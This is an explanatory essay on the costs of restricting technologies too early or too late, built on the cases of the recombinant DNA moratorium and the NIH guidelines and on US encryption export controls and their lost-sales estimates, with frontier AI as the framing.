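# The costs of restricting technologies too early or too late, and what they suggest for frontier AI

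## What does it mean to restrict a technology too early or too late?

Governments restrict technologies by, for example, banning a product, requiring a licence to export it, or capping how much of a substance a manufacturer may use. Scientists sometimes restrict their own work by agreeing to stop certain experiments. A restriction that comes before anyone understands the danger may stop useful work without preventing any harm, while one that comes decades after the first warnings exposes people to harm they could have avoided. Legislators and companies now face this choice of timing with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, while researchers still disagree about how dangerous those models are.

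Four older technologies offer a record to judge by, and they differ enough to be worth comparing. The first is recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another. In 1974 the scientists who had developed it paused some of their own experiments. The second is encryption, the scrambling of messages. The US government long treated encryption as a weapon under its export rules. The other two are lead in petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerant and aerosol gases that damage the ozone layer.

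### The two errors

A premature restriction comes before the evidence justifies it, or targets a danger that proves small, so it adds little safety to offset its drawbacks. A delayed restriction comes well after credible warnings, and avoidable harm builds up in the meantime.

Writers on environmental regulation use a stricter pair of terms, regulatory false positives and regulatory false negatives. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner define a false positive as a case where authorities acted against a suspected risk and later evidence shows with at least "high confidence" that the risk was absent. They take that threshold from a scale that climate scientists use, on which high confidence means 67 to 95 per cent. A false negative is a real risk that authorities left alone despite early warnings. Most of the cases in the European Environment Agency's *Late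 lessons from early warnings* (2013) are false negatives.

These terms differ slightly from the everyday ideas of "too early" and "too late". A rule against a real but tiny risk would not count as a false positive, even if it cost far more than it saved. False positives are also hard to establish, because scientists can rarely prove that something is safe. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer, the UN body that classifies carcinogens, had placed only one substance in its category for probable non-carcinogens. Any count of false positives, including their own survey of 88 alleged false alarms, therefore leaves out rules whose worth is still in dispute.

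### Narrow and broad senses of dual use

People often call technologies like these "dual-use", a term with several meanings. Its meaning in export control is narrow. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, a summary of European Union law, defines dual-use items as those with both civil and military uses. *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* (Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens, 2026) traces the term to a 1993 text on weapons of mass destruction, whose writers already assumed that readers knew the idea. If criminal uses count alongside military ones, encryption and recombinant DNA both fit the narrow sense. A cipher that protects bank transfers can also protect a spy's messages, and the methods that let bacteria produce human insulin could help someone make a more dangerous germ.

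Leaded petrol and CFCs do not fit that definition, or the looser one in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026), under which a technology has a good primary purpose and a harmful secondary use that its developers did not intend. Leaded petrol did harm without being misused, because every car that ran on it released lead in its exhaust. Leaded petrol and CFCs are dual-use only in the broadest sense, as technologies whose ordinary use brings both benefit and serious harm.

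What a restriction can achieve depends on whether a technology does harm in ordinary use or only when someone misuses it. If ordinary use is harmful, any cut in use reduces the harm, as when drivers burn less fuel. Restricting a technology that is harmful only when misused helps only so far as it keeps the technology from wrongdoers, and honest users bear the burden meanwhile. Recombinant DNA does not fit neatly into either category, because the scientists who paused their work in 1974 worried more about accidents than about weapons.

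### Collingridge's dilemma

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known explanation of why both errors keep happening. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the harm is plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

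Chesterman's *When to Regulate AI* illustrates the first half of the dilemma with a 1906 Royal Commission on the motor car. The commissioners tried to anticipate the car's harms, but they thought the main one would be the dust that cars threw up from Britain's roads and missed the carbon emissions. Transport now produces about a quarter of the world's energy-related carbon dioxide.

The second half results from what Collingridge called entrenchment, as firms build specialised plants and customers arrange their lives around the product. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds that groups with an interest in the technology gather around it and resist controls. Genus and Stirling explain that competition can make entrenchment worse when rivals all refine the same design and stop exploring alternatives.

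Collingridge put little faith in better forecasting and wanted decisions that people could correct cheaply. He called the expense of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost". Many small power stations, for example, leave more room to change course than a few very large ones. Economists call the value of keeping alternatives open "option value". But Croy (1996) points out in *Collingridge and Educational Technology* that keeping decisions correctable also costs money, because someone must pay for monitoring the technology, for the errors that occur and for the wait while others fix them. Society may also give up the economies of scale that made the inflexible design attractive.

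The dilemma does not arise with every technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that industrial countries have managed many hazards well, especially when a new machine causes a familiar kind of harm. For example, a pollutant has the same chemistry even when a new type of engine emits it. Regulators have also done comparatively well with complex systems such as civil aviation, where engineers build in layers of protection, and with risks that arise in research before anyone sells a product. They have struggled with newly discovered mechanisms of harm, risks that depend on how people respond to an invention, and diffuse capabilities that are hard to define.

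The four cases suggest that the dilemma is less general than its fame implies. Lead was already known to be poisonous, so ignorance explains little of the delay in removing it from petrol. CFCs fit the dilemma much better, because nobody had described how they destroy ozone before 1974. The risk from recombinant DNA came from research that was at first confined to a few laboratories, whose leaders could agree among themselves to pause. Encryption doesn't fit the first half of the dilemma, because it consists largely of mathematics that anyone can copy, and governments found it hard to contain even while the civilian market was young.

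### Reasonable at the time, or right in the end?

Most people accept in principle that a sensible decision can turn out badly and a careless one can turn out well, but they forget it once they know the outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8 per cent of patients. On a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the odds were the same in both versions.

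Twenty students are weak evidence for a general claim, and each of them saw both outcomes. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people who each saw only one. The gap widened, with the physician's decision scoring 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure. It appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count. Neither study tested judgments of regulators, but it would be surprising if historians and legislators did not share this bias.

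A related error, hindsight bias, leads people who know an outcome to overestimate how likely it was beforehand. Because of these two biases, people who know that no epidemic followed the gene-splicing experiments tend to dismiss the 1974 pause as foolish. The unrestricted use of CFCs in the 1950s likewise tends to look negligent to anyone who knows how they damaged the ozone layer.

Baron and Hershey accept outcomes as evidence in two ways. When an observer cannot tell what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision. The results of a series of similar decisions also show how often a type of risk occurs, which can improve the next estimate. But four cases are a small sample, and people remember them partly because of how they ended.

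A fair judgement of timing has to begin with what people could have known. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* distinguishes ignorance of information that exists but does not reach decision-makers from ignorance of information that nobody has. For CFCs before 1974, the agency leans towards the second kind, but it adds that chemists knew how long the gases persist and could have treated that as a warning. Lead is mainly an example of the first kind. Collingridge noted that a few experts can come to dominate a field of research, which Genus and Stirling call the "Kehoe" problem. Kehoe was the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, and his findings fixed a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. Officials who relied on him were following the expert consensus of their day, which rested heavily on his work.

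For this reason the agency asked the contributors to its case studies to measure delay from the first credible scientific warning. People can disagree about which warnings are credible, but this is still a better starting point than the date of the invention, which would mean blaming people for failing to foresee what no one had yet imagined.

### How to count the cost

Estimating the losses from restricting a technology too early or too late requires a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened had the restriction come earlier, later or never. For a research moratorium, that means guessing which experiments scientists would have run during the pause and whether colleagues abroad ran them anyway. Chesterman writes that American researchers fell behind their foreign counterparts when the United States limited stem cell research in 2001. The American loss overstates the loss to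 science as a whole, because some of the work went on elsewhere. For a late ban, the counterfactual includes the effects of the substitute. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) devotes a chapter to the hazards of MTBE, an additive that refiners used in place of lead.

The time span an estimate covers also matters. Andersen and Clubb's *Understanding and accounting for the costs of inaction* reports that skin cancers from ozone loss peak only after about 60 years, so an estimate that stopped at 20 years would miss most of them. An estimate must also list who bears the losses, since a total can hide a transfer from children to shareholders.

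The next step, comparing money with health, is the hardest. For lead, researchers estimated how many IQ points a child loses from a given exposure, and economists estimated that each lost point lowers lifetime income by 2 to 3 per cent. Because that income lies decades ahead, they discount it by dividing a sum due in *t* years by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the yearly discount rate. At 10 per cent, €1,000 due in 40 years is worth about €22 today, and at 1.4 per cent it is worth about €573.

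Andersen and Clubb report how estimates of the damage from a gram of lead vary with the discount rate. A US study with a 10 per cent rate implied damage of 8 cents in 1983 money, an estimate at 1.4 per cent came to €1.50, and a European study that did not discount at all implied €5.90 in 2004 money. Such studies also differ in other assumptions, such as how much lead enters food, but the discount rate has a decisive influence, and a high rate makes the harm from almost any delay look small.

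Deaths raise a similar problem. Economists can value each death that a rule prevents or each year of life it saves, and the second method gives less weight to victims who are already old. The estimated annual cost of air pollution in the European Union was €427 billion by the first method and €276 billion by the second. The European Environment Agency concludes that no credible method can reduce the pros and cons to a single figure. That seems right, but a range with stated assumptions can still settle a decision when even its low end exceeds the cost of acting, as it did for many European air pollution measures.

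Politicians rarely see the costs of preventing harm and the costs of inaction equally well. The European Environment Agency says the costs of prevention are usually "tangible, clearly allocated and often short term". A manufacturer knows which factory will close and can name the workers. The costs of inaction come later and fall on scattered people, many of whom never learn what made them ill. In the 1970s, Andersen and Clubb recall, critics of sulphur controls called the pollution a "million dollar problem with a billion dollar solution", but the damage also ran to billions once economists counted the deaths. From its case histories, the agency suspects that politicians' lack of will to act when costs and benefits conflicted mattered even more than the availability of trustworthy information.

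The pattern holds best for pollution. Restricting research can itself cause hidden harm, because patients don't know which drugs would otherwise have been discovered. Limits on encryption could cause both visible and hidden harm, since a software firm can count lost sales at once but its customers may not notice weaker security until years later.

Dates are easier to establish than costs, though they vary by place. The European Union capped lead in petrol in 1981 and banned leaded petrol in 2000, and six countries still allowed it in January 2011, according to Andersen and Clubb. There was no first scientific warning about encryption, because the fear of it came from intelligence agencies that had always regarded ciphers as military equipment.

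| Technology | First warning | First restriction | Full or strictest restriction | Relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1973, from scientists in the field | 1974, voluntary pause on some experiments | 1976, US rules for federally funded research | From 1979 |
| Encryption | No single date | Cold War export controls | No full ban in the US; strict export licensing into the 1990s | 1996 and 2000 |
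| Leaded petrol | 1922–25, around the start of US sales | 1924, local US bans; lasting national limits in the 1970s | 1996 in the US, 2000 in the EU, 2021 worldwide | Local US bans ended in the 1920s |
| CFCs | 1974 | 1978, US ban on most aerosol uses | End of production in 1996 (developed countries) and 2010 (developing countries), with exemptions | None |

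## Was the recombinant DNA moratorium unnecessary, and what did it cost?

In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain gene-splicing experiments, and their colleagues did so for seven months. The accident they feared never happened. Critics call the episode a needless restriction, while admirers call it a model of scientific responsibility. The argument is muddled because people often use "the moratorium" for both the pause and the US government rules that followed it, which lasted much longer and were much more burdensome.

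### Gene splicing and the feared hazard

A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for making a protein. Bacteria keep most of their genes on a chromosome, but many also carry small loops of DNA called plasmids. Bernard Talbot, an official at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), described how DNA is spliced in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983). A researcher extracts plasmids from a bacterium and opens them with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA at particular points. The researcher then cuts up DNA from another organism, such as a frog or a person, and mixes it with the plasmids. Some plasmids close up again with a piece of the foreign DNA inside. When such a plasmid is put back into a bacterium, the bacterium copies the plasmid every time it divides. The foreign DNA is usually less than a thousandth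 of the total, but it can be enough to make the bacterium produce a human protein.

The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might carry tumour genes into people's intestines. That autumn, Berg postponed the experiment after consulting other scientists, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Donald Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH in 1975 and spent much of the next six years on the subject.

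Some reassuring evidence already existed. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and experts at a January 1973 meeting had seen no sign that their cancer rates had changed, though a fuller search had yet to be done.

Splicing then became much easier, because researchers found an enzyme that leaves "sticky" ends on the DNA it cuts, so pieces from different sources readily join. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used it to combine two plasmids that made bacteria resistant to antibiotics. When Boyer described this work at a conference in June 1973, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The academy turned to Berg. By then, other scientists were requesting plasmids for the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, and he told Time's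 *Doomsday* (1977) that he "was really shocked."

### What scientists agreed to put off

Berg and ten colleagues, including Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, published their request in the journal *Science* on 26 July 1974 under the title *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists to defer two types of experiment:

- Type 1 meant building new plasmids that might give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where the strain did not already have it. It also covered new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with those combinations already existed in nature.
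- Type 2 meant joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

They also asked colleagues to weigh carefully any plan to put other animal DNA into bacteria, because that DNA might contain sequences related to tumour viruses, but they did not ask anyone to stop. They acknowledged in the letter that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists would have to postpone or even abandon some worthwhile work.

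About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the pause. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) concluded in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most of the work could go ahead if laboratories matched their precautions to four levels of estimated risk. They recommended that scientists still defer some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. The organisers expected these classifications to be revised up or down later.

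The conference dealt almost entirely with accidents. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told participants at the outset to leave aside the genetic engineering of humans and military uses of gene splicing. In *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), the historian Doogab Yi writes that the organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the question of who should control research, but did not invite him. The safety record since then is therefore evidence about the risk of accidents, but much weaker evidence about deliberate misuse.

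### From a pause to a rulebook

On 23 June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that bound its own laboratories and everyone it funded. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, as the agency acknowledged in its *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. Other federal agencies adopted them, and most companies followed them voluntarily.

The guidelines prohibited some experiments and assigned each of the others a level of physical and biological containment. The physical levels ran from P1 to P4. P1 meant the ordinary practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory, and P2 added safety cabinets for certain operations. P3 laboratories drew air inwards through the whole room to keep germs from drifting out. At P4, workers handled everything through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets, in a building with airlocks and showers.

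Biological containment meant using bacteria that would struggle to live outside the laboratory. At the lowest level, EK1, researchers used K-12, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that rarely settles in the human gut. EK2 required K-12 bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. EK3 also required scientists to confirm the weakness by feeding the bacteria to animals.

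The NIH had promised frequent revisions but set no procedure for making them. Fredrickson admits in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the rules needed revision within six months but stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. His advisory committee began work on a new version in January 1977 and published a draft that September. Two rounds of public hearings followed. The second draft and its supporting documents filled 136 pages of the *Federal Register*, and Fredrickson's superiors at the health department examined it closely before the NIH issued it in December 1978.

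That revision included a procedure for further changes, and the guidelines then loosened quickly. Judith Johnson, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, recorded the main steps in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982).

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments; exemptions for those of least concern; a set procedure for revision |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for some K-12 work; many researchers now notify only a local committee |
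| November 1980 | Lower containment for more host cells; further changes to notification |
| July 1981 | Exemption for research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Guidelines reorganised, but still compulsory for institutions with NIH funding; some experiments still need prior review |

About 80 per cent of studies used *E. coli* K-12, so the exemption of July 1981 lifted restrictions on most of the field, seven years after the letter in *Science*.

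### How the estimated risk fell

In June 1977, specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to pool what they knew about K-12. Talbot reports that they agreed it was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a disease-causing germ. The first big change, the revision of 1978, drew heavily on that judgement rather than on an experiment.

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at the NIH, tested this fear directly. They chose polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice and infects them very easily, so even a small hazard would probably show. They spliced polyoma DNA into weakened K-12 bacteria, then fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. They checked for infection by testing the mice for antibodies to the virus. Bacteria carrying the viral DNA in a plasmid did not infect the mice with polyoma by either route. Some forms of the spliced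 DNA did cause infection when purified and injected directly, but far less readily than the virus itself. Putting the tumour virus's genes into K-12 therefore appeared to make them safer to handle.

The results, published in 1979, were strong evidence against the specific accident that Pollack had imagined. They were less relevant to toxins or antibiotic resistance, and findings from one mouse virus might not hold for every virus. But the researchers had deliberately tested a bad case, so the result was more informative than thousands of uneventful experiments with harmless genes.

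The test could have come sooner. The 1974 letter had asked the NIH for a programme of experiments to measure the hazards, but the agency did not propose a formal plan for one until April 1979. Opponents of the polyoma study also sued to block it in May 1977, and the court did not rule for the government until March 1978. In the preface to his memoir, Fredrickson complains that the Asilomar rules, which were meant to last until scientists knew more, "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks".

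Later experience answered many of the questions the experiments left open. In 1983, Talbot reported that scientists in thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones without demonstrating any actual hazard. Containment alone probably doesn't explain that record, because the record continued after the NIH exempted most work with *E. coli* K-12. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* notes that three decades of research had not accidentally produced a new epidemic germ.

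### What the pause and the rules each cost

The pause itself delayed little research. It lasted seven months and covered two types of experiment, leaving most gene splicing unaffected. For some researchers, however, it effectively continued after February 1975. The Asilomar recommendations allowed them to put animal-virus genes into bacteria only if the bacteria had been shown to be unable to thrive outside the laboratory, and such strains were still being developed.

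The guidelines were more burdensome because they applied to far more work. Universities had to build P3 laboratories, and the NIH installed a P4 laboratory in a trailer at its headquarters and converted part of an old germ-warfare centre. Scientists were especially irritated that they needed the agency's approval for every change to a project under way. Fredrickson estimated that the subject took up at least half of his time between 1976 and 1978.

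The usual figure for the total delay comes from LeRoy Walters, an ethicist at Georgetown University. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, he wrote in December 2000 that Asilomar and the NIH advisory committee had probably not set research back "by more than 2 or 3 years at the most". This is an informed guess, as Walters offers no calculation. He was a former member of the committee and admired its work, so he may have been inclined to think the delay short. But he had also followed the field closely, and he gives the figure as an upper limit.

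That limit looks too high. The strictest rules lasted about two and a half years, so a delay that long would mean research had almost stopped while they were in force, and it had not. The average delay was probably shorter, with long delays for researchers working on animal viruses and little or none for many others.

A better estimate would require comparing the United States with a country that carried on without restrictions, but there was no obvious candidate. Scientists abroad also observed the pause, and Walters thinks other industrial countries later relaxed their policies roughly in parallel with the United States. This kept work from simply moving overseas.

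### The race to make insulin

Human insulin shows in more detail how the guidelines affected a useful product. Diabetics already had insulin from pigs and cattle, but bacteria carrying the human gene might produce a plentiful supply of human insulin. Three groups competed to make it, and the guidelines affected the work of each.

Axel Ullrich began cloning the rat insulin gene at UCSF in January 1977, using a plasmid called pBR322. He thought the NIH had cleared it, but the agency had not yet certified it. Yi reports that the laboratory discovered the breach on 4 February but kept studying the clones and found that one contained part of the insulin gene. The scientists eventually destroyed the clones and published an experiment that used a different, certified plasmid. Some people doubted that account because the group had finished the published experiment only three weeks after the NIH certified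 that plasmid. An observer in Boyer's UCSF laboratory wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard chose to comply. Work with the human gene required a P4 laboratory, so the researchers travelled to one in Britain, but they managed to clone only rat genes there.

The winner, Genentech, avoided the problem by using synthetic genes. Boyer had founded the company in 1976 with Robert Swanson, a young venture capitalist. The guidelines were strict about human DNA largely because a natural fragment might include unknown genes, perhaps those of a dormant virus. A gene that chemists had built from scratch did not pose this risk. In February 1977, Boyer arranged for Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura at the City of Hope Hospital, near Los Angeles, to synthesise one for insulin. Riggs later recalled that the controversy over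 recombinant DNA "actually influenced a change in the plan". In December 1977, the team announced bacteria that made somatostatin, a smaller human hormone, and in September 1978 it produced human insulin. The drug company Eli Lilly then signed a contract with Genentech.

All of this happened before the guidelines were first relaxed, so it is hard to believe that they delayed insulin by two or three years. Without them, Gilbert or Goodman, the head of Ullrich's laboratory, might have succeeded some months earlier. This would have helped diabetics little, since most could use animal insulin. Yi's argument that the guidelines helped determine who won seems better supported than any claim that they delayed the drug. The guidelines also had the unplanned benefit of pushing Genentech towards synthetic genes, and the patents on that method became fundamental to the biotechnology industry.

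Insulin may not be typical, though. It is a small protein, so its gene was relatively easy to build, and a company with investors could pay for building it to get around the restrictions. A university laboratory that wanted to study a large viral gene did not have that option. Historians know much less about those projects because experiments that were never done leave few records.

### The city that stopped research

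In the summer of 1976, Cambridge, Massachusetts, added its own moratorium. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, an old foe of Harvard, warned, in remarks quoted by Time, that something could crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein". The city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to halt work that needed P3 or P4 laboratories while a board of citizens studied the question.

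The board's members included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, and none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA when they started. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended in January 1977 that research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. The council agreed in February, so the direct effect was a delay of a little over half a year in the more tightly contained research at two universities.

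Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Some people credit the ordinance, because companies knew early on which rules they would face and residents had already debated the research. This is plausible, but Harvard and MIT would have attracted biotechnology firms anyway, and the San Francisco area became a centre of the industry at about the same time. San Francisco is an imperfect comparison, though, because Berkeley and neighbouring Emeryville also made the NIH guidelines compulsory. Cambridge's growth does at least show that its moratorium did not drive the industry away for good, as some had feared.

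### Watson's regret and Berg's defence

Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, was among the first to turn against the restrictions. At Asilomar he voted against the organisers' statement, as did Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Others took longer to change their minds. Maxine Singer, who had helped raise the alarm in 1973 and organise Asilomar, was complaining by early 1979 that the NIH was relaxing its rules too slowly. In 1981 Baltimore and his colleague Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but a working group rejected the idea.

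Berg has continued to defend the pause. He argues that scientists won public trust by being the first to draw attention to the dangers of their own research (Grace 2015, *The Asilomar Conference*). Katja Grace, who studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the risks of AI, lists two further benefits. The scientists avoided a federal law, and laboratories generally became safer at a time when many newcomers to the field had never learned to handle germs. Fredrickson recalls that researchers used to transfer viruses by sucking them up through a glass tube, with only a cotton plug to protect their mouths.

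Congress seriously considered regulating recombinant DNA research by law. Members introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977 alone, and one proposal would have stopped all the research until a risk assessment was complete. Two major bills cleared their committees, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate. A statute would probably have been harder to loosen than the NIH guidelines, which the agency could amend every few months once it had a procedure for doing so.

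It is less clear that the pause kept Congress from legislating. The scientists' warning brought the subject to Congress's attention, and Fredrickson, who supported the original decision, wrote that it led to "dangerous overreaction and exploitation". The bills stalled partly because scientists lobbied hard against them and partly because legislators disagreed with one another. If Berg had kept quiet, Congress might have stayed out of the matter. It might also have reacted much more harshly if a journalist had revealed that biologists were privately worried about putting tumour genes into gut bacteria. Scientists were already discussing the hazard at open meetings, so Berg probably couldn't have kept it quiet for long.

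The claim about trust is also hard to test. Walters contrasts the biologists' candour with officials' false reassurances about contaminated blood early in the AIDS epidemic and about beef during the mad cow disease outbreak. But protesters disrupted a National Academy of Sciences forum in 1977, and some critics suspected that the scientists' assurances had commercial motives. Their suspicion had some basis, since Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, during the pause that both men had endorsed.

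Judged by the outcome, the restrictions were premature. Grace concludes that the dangers, at least from accidents, appear to have been "close to non-existent". She also found that the weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers believed, so the precautions would have protected people less well than intended if the danger had been real. But when the advisory committee drafted looser guidelines in 1981, it still warned against giving bacteria new toxin genes or new drug resistance, essentially the experiments that the letter had called Type 1.

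People still disagree about whether the scientists should have known better in 1974. They had little direct evidence, and time to think was worth a seven-month delay. But they did not fully use what was already known. Microbiologists had found that mutant organisms were usually feeble, and Bernard Davis, a Harvard microbiologist, argued that natural selection would work against the new bacteria as well. Fredrickson says that the molecular biologists who wrote the guidelines should have brought in experts on infection, who understood how unlikely K-12 was to start an epidemic. Such experts were available in 1975, and the NIH could have held a meeting like the one at Falmouth before it issued the guidelines instead of a year afterwards.

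## What did the early controls on encryption cost?

Most gene-splicing research in the United States was free of special rules within seven years of the 1974 pause. Export controls on encryption lasted much longer, from the Cold War until the government largely gave them up in January 2000. In 2016, researchers were still finding security holes that the controls had left behind. American software companies complained mainly about lost sales, but those proved very hard to measure, and there is much better evidence about the security holes.

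### Why a 40-bit key is weak

In a traditional cipher, the sender and the recipient share one secret key, a number that scrambles and unscrambles the message. Strangers have no safe way to agree on that key. Public-key encryption, which American academics first published in the 1970s, gives each person two linked keys, one public and one private. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can unscramble it. In RSA, the best-known system, the public key includes the product of two large prime numbers, and an attacker who can factor that product (recover the two primes) can work out the private key. Public-key systems are slow, so a web browser normally uses one only to agree on a traditional key with the website, then encrypts everything else with that key.

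A 40-bit key is a string of 40 zeros and ones, so it has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and a computer can try them all. In January 1996 a student at MIT found a 40-bit key in eight days with one $83,000 graphics computer, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a review of US policy that Congress had requested. The machine tested about 830,000 keys a second and would have needed 15 days to try every one. Each extra bit doubles the work, so trying every 56-bit key would have taken the same machine 65,536 times as long, or about 2,700 years. RSA keys have to be much longer to give the same protection, because an attacker can break them by factoring a number, which is far quicker than trying every possible key.

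### Encryption as a munition

US law classed encryption as a munition. Americans could use any encryption at home, but exporters needed permission from the State Department, which relied on advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency that intercepts foreign communications. Until 1983 every export needed its own licence. The National Research Council concluded that the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad and to let the government monitor and influence what companies were developing.

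The export rules also covered technical knowledge, and universities were unsure whether they could legally teach cryptography to foreign graduate students. Admiral Bobby Inman, then the NSA's director, said in a public speech that he worried the government had too little power over such work. But by 1980 the Justice Department had concluded that applying the rules to publications was unconstitutional, according to *Regulating Contested Reality* in Technology's Stories.

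The 40-bit limit came from a 1992 agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group. Companies could sell mass-market software abroad under the Commerce Department's easier rules if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits and any RSA keys protecting them were no longer than 512 bits. The National Research Council could find no analysis behind the number 40 and thought it was probably a political compromise. Banks could buy encryption of any strength for moving money.

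In April 1993 the Clinton administration tried a different approach, known as key escrow. It proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly while two government agencies each held half of a key to every chip. With legal authority, investigators could obtain both halves and listen in. The public sent about 300 letters against the plan and two in favour, but the government adopted it as a voluntary standard. The FBI bought about 9,000 Clipper devices to get the market started, but few others bought them.

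The administration then promoted key escrow by easing export rules for products that let someone recover the key. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that export rules could also shape what Americans bought, because most companies did not want to pay for separate domestic and foreign versions.

### Zimmermann, Karn and Bernstein

By 1993, Phil Zimmermann was under criminal investigation. He had written PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting e-mail, and someone else had posted it on the internet, where foreigners could copy it. The Justice Department closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. The export rules did not mention how many people used a program, but the National Research Council thought the real concern was PGP's growing popularity, since 20 million copies abroad might be a threat in a way that two would not. Export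 officials later also investigated the company that sold PGP. In *The History of Code is Free Speech*, hoffmang9, an insider, recalls that the developers took their computers home every night in case the FBI raided the office.

Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export a cryptography textbook that had the code for several ciphers printed in it. The department allowed him to export the book but not a floppy disk containing the same code. The National Research Council wrote that the system, pushed to such extremes, "appears to be manifestly ridiculous", but it also noted that the decision had some logic. Typing in the code takes effort and introduces mistakes, and officials hoped that several small barriers would add up.

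Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in February 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program and discuss it at open meetings. In April 1996, Judge Marilyn Patel refused to dismiss the case and held that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment. She later ruled in his favour, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The appeals court then ordered a rehearing, but the government relaxed the rules before it happened, so the courts never settled the question.

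The government relaxed the controls in stages. At the end of 1996, President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department. Companies could now export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery, a condition that the government dropped in 1998. Congress was also pressing for change, and a bill discussed at a 1999 Senate hearing would have allowed exports of strong encryption whenever foreign products of the same strength were generally available. In January 2000 the Commerce Department went further and let companies sell retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single government review.

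### Counting lost sales

Companies found it hard to say what counted as a lost sale. A foreign customer might never invite an American company to bid, either because of the export rules or because the company's prices were too high. Most encryption was also a minor feature of a larger product, such as a word processor. If a customer rejected the word processor because its encryption was weak, the company lost the price of the whole product.

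Most of the early estimates came from trade groups whose members wanted the controls lifted.

| Estimate by | What it covered | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Software Publishers Association, citing a survey | Known losses in 1993 | $160 million |
| Business Software Alliance, 1993 | Company revenue "at risk" | $6–9 billion |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | Possible lost sales of encryption products in 2000 | $3–6 billion |
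| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | Possible lost sales of related computer systems in 2000 | $30–60 billion |
| Economic Strategy Institute, 1998 | Direct and indirect losses over five years | $35–96 billion |

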